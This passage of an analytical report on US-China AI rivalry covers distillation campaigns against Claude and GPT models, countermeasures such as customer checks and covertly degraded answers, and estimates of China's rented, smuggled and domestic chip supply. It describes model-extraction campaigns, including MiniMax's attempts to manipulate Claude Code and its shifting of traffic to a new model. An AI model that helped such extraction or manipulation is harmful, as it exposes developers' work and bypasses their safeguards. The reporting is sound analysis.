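| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
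| Z.AI | Billions of tokens of text from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

If both Anthropic and the agencies are right about Alibaba, it ran at least two campaigns, because Anthropic's letter concerned the spring of 2026.

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, which they said left out the cost of the data it had distilled. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it had ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

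The advisory is stronger evidence than a company's complaint because the agencies can draw on intelligence and compare several companies' accounts. But some of its evidence probably came from those companies, so it is only partly independent of them. It imposed no penalty on any of the six.

### How much distillation helps

To distill a stronger model, a developer collects that model's answers to chosen tasks, often with the reasoning written out. The developer discards the poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. In a 2024 project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

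DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in its R1 paper in January 2025. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways and tested each version on a difficult American mathematics competition. The version trained by trial and error solved 47 percent of the problems, while the version trained on worked answers from the much larger R1 solved 72.6 percent. Because R1 is DeepSeek's own model, the result shows how well distillation works but not how much DeepSeek relied on American companies' models.

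Earlier research found less benefit from distillation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style well but improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. DeepSeek's experiment started with a much stronger model and used examples that better matched the test. Distillation seems to work best for teaching a capable model a particular skill.

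The amounts of text involved also suggest that distillation can't replace most of a model's training. Suppose each exchange in the Alibaba campaign produced 2,000 tokens of text:

28.8 million × 2,000 ≈ 58 billion tokens

That is about 0.3 percent of the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen2.5-72B was trained on. Programming sessions can be much longer, but even ten times as much text would be only about 3 percent. A developer still needs chips for the basic training, which is one reason Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips abroad. But distilled text is much more useful per token than ordinary web pages, especially near the end of training.

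A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their account fits the technical evidence better, though they may have had a reason to play down distillation, just as the official had a reason to emphasize it. Chinese models have tended to trail American ones, but this is weak evidence that they learned mainly from American outputs, because companies with fewer chips would probably trail anyway.

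The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. In an April 2026 White House memo, science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

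China defends distillation as a standard technique, and it is common. Anthropic distills its own models to make cheaper versions, and the three US agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission and under false names. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting if a company had stolen intellectual property, but they made no specific promises. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator what kinds of distillation are acceptable, which suggests that they see some risk in going beyond them.

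### What could stop it

Stricter customer checks would make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters often signed up as one of these. But if a lab asked everyone for a passport, it would lose many honest customers to competitors. A reseller with a real office and customers in Singapore would probably pass even the stricter checks.

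Labs could require resellers and cloud platforms to identify their customers, much as the November 2026 chip rule requires of foreign data centers. The chip rule could cover a Singapore firm that uses rented chips in Johor to serve a model to users in Beijing, but not a firm that forwards those users' requests to Claude in a Virginia data center.

Sharing account data among labs would help more against large networks. If Anthropic discovers a network of 20,000 accounts, OpenAI can look for the same patterns before it has been targeted for months. The White House has promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. But if one lab misidentifies an honest customer, that customer could lose access to several labs at once. Labs may also worry that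 agreeing on whom to refuse could violate antitrust law.

In September the agencies suggested a more troubling measure, that labs could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This would spoil the distillers' training data, but The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

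Sanctions would punish companies after the fact. Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would restrict its access to American technology but might not directly bar it from using Claude, since BIS has usually treated such use as a service. Treasury sanctions that forbid Americans to deal with a company would cover services too. A distiller that already uses false names might ignore the sanctions, but its resellers could lose their banks and suppliers. Alibaba would have much more to lose than DeepSeek, because it sells cloud services abroad and its shares trade in New York. The trade truce makes sanctions on a company as large as Alibaba less likely, since the government hasn't even published its decision to list DeepSeek.

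The remaining option is to give the strongest models to fewer customers. When the government began to ease its order in late June 2026, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for selected American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another American developer said it was giving its new models to a small group first, at the government's request. A lab can check a few hundred organizations much more easily than millions of accounts. But a lab that keeps a model from most customers gives up most of the revenue, so few models are likely to stay restricted for long.

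A limited release also gives less protection against distillation if a similar model is on general sale. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 but sells Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. The safeguards keep most customers from using its hacking skills, but a distiller can still learn ordinary programming from it. A limited release can delay distillers, but they can switch to a model soon after it becomes available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

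### Chinese models in American companies

In 2023 Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American systems, and the leading Chinese startup 01.AI built its model partly on Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Since then, many companies outside China have begun to build on Chinese models. Manus used Alibaba's Qwen, and in November 2025 Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen.

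American companies use Chinese open-weight models mainly because they are cheap. Business Standard reports that the models are especially popular with small and medium-sized businesses. Larger users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

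The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If the company runs the weights on its own servers, its data need not go to China. The model could still have hidden flaws, which are very hard to find by inspecting the weights, or avoid subjects Beijing censors. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A flaw would do much more harm in a power grid than in a restaurant app, so the chairs' proposal to start with government work and infrastructure makes sense.

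Some officials have discussed going further since July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. A source at a Chinese AI lab told Nikkei Asia that Congress could make it illegal to download and use Chinese models. Such a law would deter large companies, but copies of the weights are already all over the world. The law would also raise costs for American startups while competitors abroad kept using the cheaper models.

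Nvidia opposes restrictions on open-weight models, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because companies need chips to run the models, whichever country they come from. The US could do little under its own law about a Malaysian company that ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own servers, because BIS has no rule against using a Chinese model abroad. Developing more American open models would avoid most of the drawbacks of restrictions, but someone would have to pay to train them, and Chinese developers could download them too.

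## How much computing power China gets, and by which routes

Chinese developers that learn from American models still need chips to train and run their own. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organization, estimated that data centers abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's AI computing power by the end of that year and 31 percent a year later. About three-quarters of this rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. IFP made the estimate before BIS restricted remote access, so its 2027 forecast is roughly what could have been expected without the new rule.

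### Counting in H100s

China uses many kinds of chips, so researchers count them in H100-equivalents. The usual method, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, divides a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. A million chips half as fast as an H100 count as 500,000. The method ignores differences in memory and software, so it probably overstates what Chinese chips can do in practice.

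IFP put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the fall of 2026 and expected it to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The estimate included Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. IFP attributed 24 percent of the 4.6 million, or about 1.1 million, to rented capacity.

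In November, ChinaTalk estimated almost the same amount of rented capacity, about 1.2 million H100s, but put it at a fifth of China's supply. That implies a total of about 6 million, which differs from the other estimate's total by more than a million.

Even the estimate of rented computing power depends on guesses about who the tenants are. Three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that the research group Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. Capacity hidden behind a local company, or spread among small sites, would be much harder to find. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit includes cloud capacity that American AI companies aren't known to be using, so it is a poor guide to the likely amount. The article favors the lower figure, if press reports are accurate.

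### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling have risen as more cases have become public. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000.

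The low end of Epoch's range is the best supported, because indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. Anything above that number is an estimate of undetected diversion.

IFP thinks smuggled chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 900,000, which is consistent with Epoch's median if smugglers moved about another 240,000 in 2026.

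### Chips bought legally or made in China

China still has many chips it bought legally. About a million Nvidia chips reached the country legally in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, though many were weaker versions that Nvidia designed to stay within US limits. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, but the size of those stockpiles isn't public.

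The licensed route could have become one of the largest. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that the January 2026 rule might allow sales of about 890,000 H200s, each roughly equal to an H100 in computing speed. Beijing in effect blocked them, so few arrived. Many are reportedly in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government could let some in if the shortage gets worse.

Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, of the kind sold for gaming and design, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These cards fall just below the export limits. If each has a TPP below 4,800, the limit for the most tightly controlled chips, it is worth at most 0.3 of an H100:

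1,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 303,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips. IFP estimated that its 2026 output would equal 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization. The B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's older H100 on 8-bit numbers, so Huawei's output would equal 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

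Huawei's own figures are compatible with that. The company says it has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs into operation. A full-size SuperPoD links 384 Ascend chips, so 1,000 of them would contain up to 384,000. Some of those chips date from before 2026, however, and each is slower than an H100.

### Adding up the routes

| Route | H100-equivalents, late 2026 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
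| Rented abroad | 1.1 million | 0.67 million to 9 million |
| Smuggled | 0.9 million | 0.29 million to 1.6 million through 2025 |
| Chinese chips, legal imports and older stock | 2.6 million | Calculated as the remainder |
| Part of the remainder: Huawei's 2026 output | 0.16 million to 0.4 million | Depends on memory supplies |
| Part of the remainder: graphics cards bought in 2026 | Up to 0.3 million | Not all may be used for AI |
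| Total | 4.6 million | About 6 million implied by ChinaTalk |

The known sources don't account for all of the remainder. Epoch says its 300,000 documented smuggled chips equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025, which implies that those legal and domestic chips came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2026 output and the graphics cards raise the total to at most 1.9 million. Other Chinese chipmakers, such as Alibaba's T-Head, may account for some of the missing 700,000, but researchers probably also disagree about how many older chips China has.

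A Chinese industry forecast provides a rough check on the remainder in the table. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" in 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the forecast is based on 16-bit numbers, as IDC's earlier ones were, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. That matches the remainder, but the match may be a coincidence because it isn't clear whether the forecast includes smuggled chips.

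Researchers have also tried working backward from what China's AI services need. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that chatbots, video generation, surveillance and other uses kept the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training gave about 558,000. The last step assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips were working at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

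Another ChinaTalk writer had separately counted chip supplies and also reached about 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because ChinaTalk considered it plausible that anywhere from 10 to 30 percent of chips were in use, which would give a total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

### If China lost half its rented chips

If Chinese companies lost half of their rented capacity and replaced none of it, China's total would fall by half of 24 percent, or 12 percent. In H100s, they would lose about 550,000 of 4.6 million. The loss shrinks if they can get more chips by other routes:

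| What replaces the rented chips | H100-equivalents replaced | Fall in China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 percent |
| A quarter more smuggled chips | 230,000 | 7 percent |
| Half as much again from Huawei, starting from 400,000 a year | 200,000 | 8 percent |
| Both | 430,000 | 3 percent |

Neither replacement would be easy. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring export permits in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. This suggests that enforcement can disrupt a smuggling route, although the customs data would not include servers that smugglers mislabeled or sent through Thailand. The new license requirements should make large purchases in Southeast Asia even harder.

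Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to expand AI chip production quickly. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips it makes in 2026 use Chinese memory, according to 80,000 Hours, and the others depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output for the year would drop to between 25,000 and 65,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable.

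Middlemen may find it easier to rent chips elsewhere. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, told Hindustan Times that they might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The worldwide data center control covers both countries, but to enforce it BIS would have to find out who was behind the lease.

The loss would be larger at the end of 2027, when IFP forecast that China would be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Losing half of them would cut China's total by 16 percent, to 7.4 million, which is still about 60 percent more than in the fall of 2026. The missing 1.4 million equals nearly five months of growth at the pace IFP expected.

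ChinaTalk's model gives a similar delay. Each 10 percent of rented capacity that the rule actually stops would set back China's most useful computing power by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would mean a delay of more than five months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which are large enough to train a leading AI model. Rented chips make up about a third of that capacity, since data centers abroad tend to have larger clusters than those using Chinese chips. An average for the whole country therefore understates how much computing power the developers of China's best AI models would lose.

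### How far ahead is the United States?

IFP says the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China. 80,000 Hours applies the same ratio to all AI computing power, which seems too high. If China's total is 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the US total would be about 74 million, more than four times what IFP expects the US to produce in 2026. IFP's claim about training alone is more plausible.

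The gap in production is wider. IFP estimated US output in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 17 million H100s. This evidently counts chips designed by American companies, since Taiwan makes most of them. Huawei's output would be 1 to 2 percent of that. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and gets a little less than 4 percent.

More factories would not close the gap soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, figures it considered very generous. Huawei's computing output would still fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and it sells far more of them.

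Comparisons of single chips vary more. Epoch says Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR version between the H100 and the H200. Part of the difference probably comes from the number format. The Ascend can work with 4-bit numbers, which the older Nvidia chips don't support directly, so it looks better in comparisons that count 4-bit speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them, which can produce a powerful system but uses more of the chips and memory that Huawei is short of.

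### What Chinese companies trained their models on

Chinese developers have long relied on foreign hardware. Epoch found that they used Western chips to train more than 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips did not appear until January 2024.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models. Remote use can still involve travel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet might have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

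In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard. The US does not allow sales of Blackwells to China. ChinaTalk describes the evidence as a "fingerprint" in six of the companies' models. A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a rental contract or a server invoice, but it is consistent with the White House's belief that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

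Even if DePue is right, the companies may not have broken US law, because they may have rented the chips abroad before the November rule. The fingerprint can't show whether a chip was in Johor or had been smuggled into Shanghai.

DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so switching to Huawei means rewriting and testing a lot of code as well as buying new hardware.

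### How close are the models?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*.

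The gap may have widened again that fall. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the Chinese lag could reach nine months. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that lowered the Chinese models' standing, so the scores don't show how much the gap had grown.

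*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to express such a gap in months. The backward-looking gap is the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model, and the forward-looking gap is the time China will take to match today's best American one. If American companies are speeding up, the forward-looking gap will be larger, but nobody can measure it until a Chinese model reaches that level.

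Neither number measures how much computing power China has. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. IFP estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models, which helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, without distillation and the other benefits of following a leader, such as copying methods that American companies have already shown to work.

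A good Chinese model is weak evidence that the chip controls have failed, because its developer may have few chips and use them well, or learn a lot from American models through distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet both Chinese companies remained competitive. A bad Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls work, either, because American companies also made distillation harder in the fall of 2026.

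### Do the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

Anthropic calls US chip controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies have stayed close to US companies only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those Chinese companies, but some of them also report chip shortages. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years.

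Smaller companies are more exposed because they have fewer chips in reserve and need new models to attract investors. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by Feng in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Zhipu (Z.AI) has already delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The remote access rule took effect only that month and gave existing data centers until February, so it can hardly explain the whole delay.

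Other analysts argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, reaching a fifth in 2025, and the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. It has also moved up the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

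The Swiss bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. IFP expected American designs to provide about 65 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2027. Both could be right, because UBS is forecasting the supply of new processors in a single year, while IFP counts all the computing power available, including older chips and those rented abroad.

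Market share is a poor measure of whether Chinese chipmakers are growing faster. If Huawei sells 20 chips in China and Nvidia sells 80, Huawei's share is 20 percent. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei still sells 20, Huawei's share rises to 100 percent while China gets 80 fewer chips.

The case that controls slow China is stronger for the next year or two. IFP argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American sales would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. The memory shortage supports this argument, because Huawei needs more memory and factory capacity far more urgently than customers.

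Over five or ten years, steady demand could matter more, because it pays for factories, engineers and better software. Beijing has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers that would use 80 percent Chinese chips (James 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*). The plan may be too ambitious for the chips available by 2028. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. But China's refusal to import H200s shows that it wants to replace Nvidia even when Washington allows sales, so American controls aren't the only cause of Huawei's growth.

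CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded in 2025 that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them. That leaves room for both effects, and better data could show which is larger:

- Total Chinese chip output would be more useful than market share, especially the part made with Chinese memory and machines. If that part grew much faster than companies had planned before the controls, the controls would probably have helped.
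- The price of Nvidia chips inside China would show how scarce they are. A large and lasting premium over prices abroad would mean that Chinese chips and smuggling were not filling the gap.
- Release dates could help separate the effect of chip controls from that of blocked distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects less distillation to delay updates to existing models first, while a lack of chips should mainly delay the large training runs behind new flagship models.

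DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test of the claim that Chinese developers can't do without Nvidia. The claim will be much weaker if DeepSeek trains the model on time with Huawei chips and it is about as close to the American models as its predecessors were. Other Chinese companies would find it hard to repeat the result if it took most of Huawei's best chips, so the test also depends on DeepSeek disclosing how many chips it used and how long the training took.
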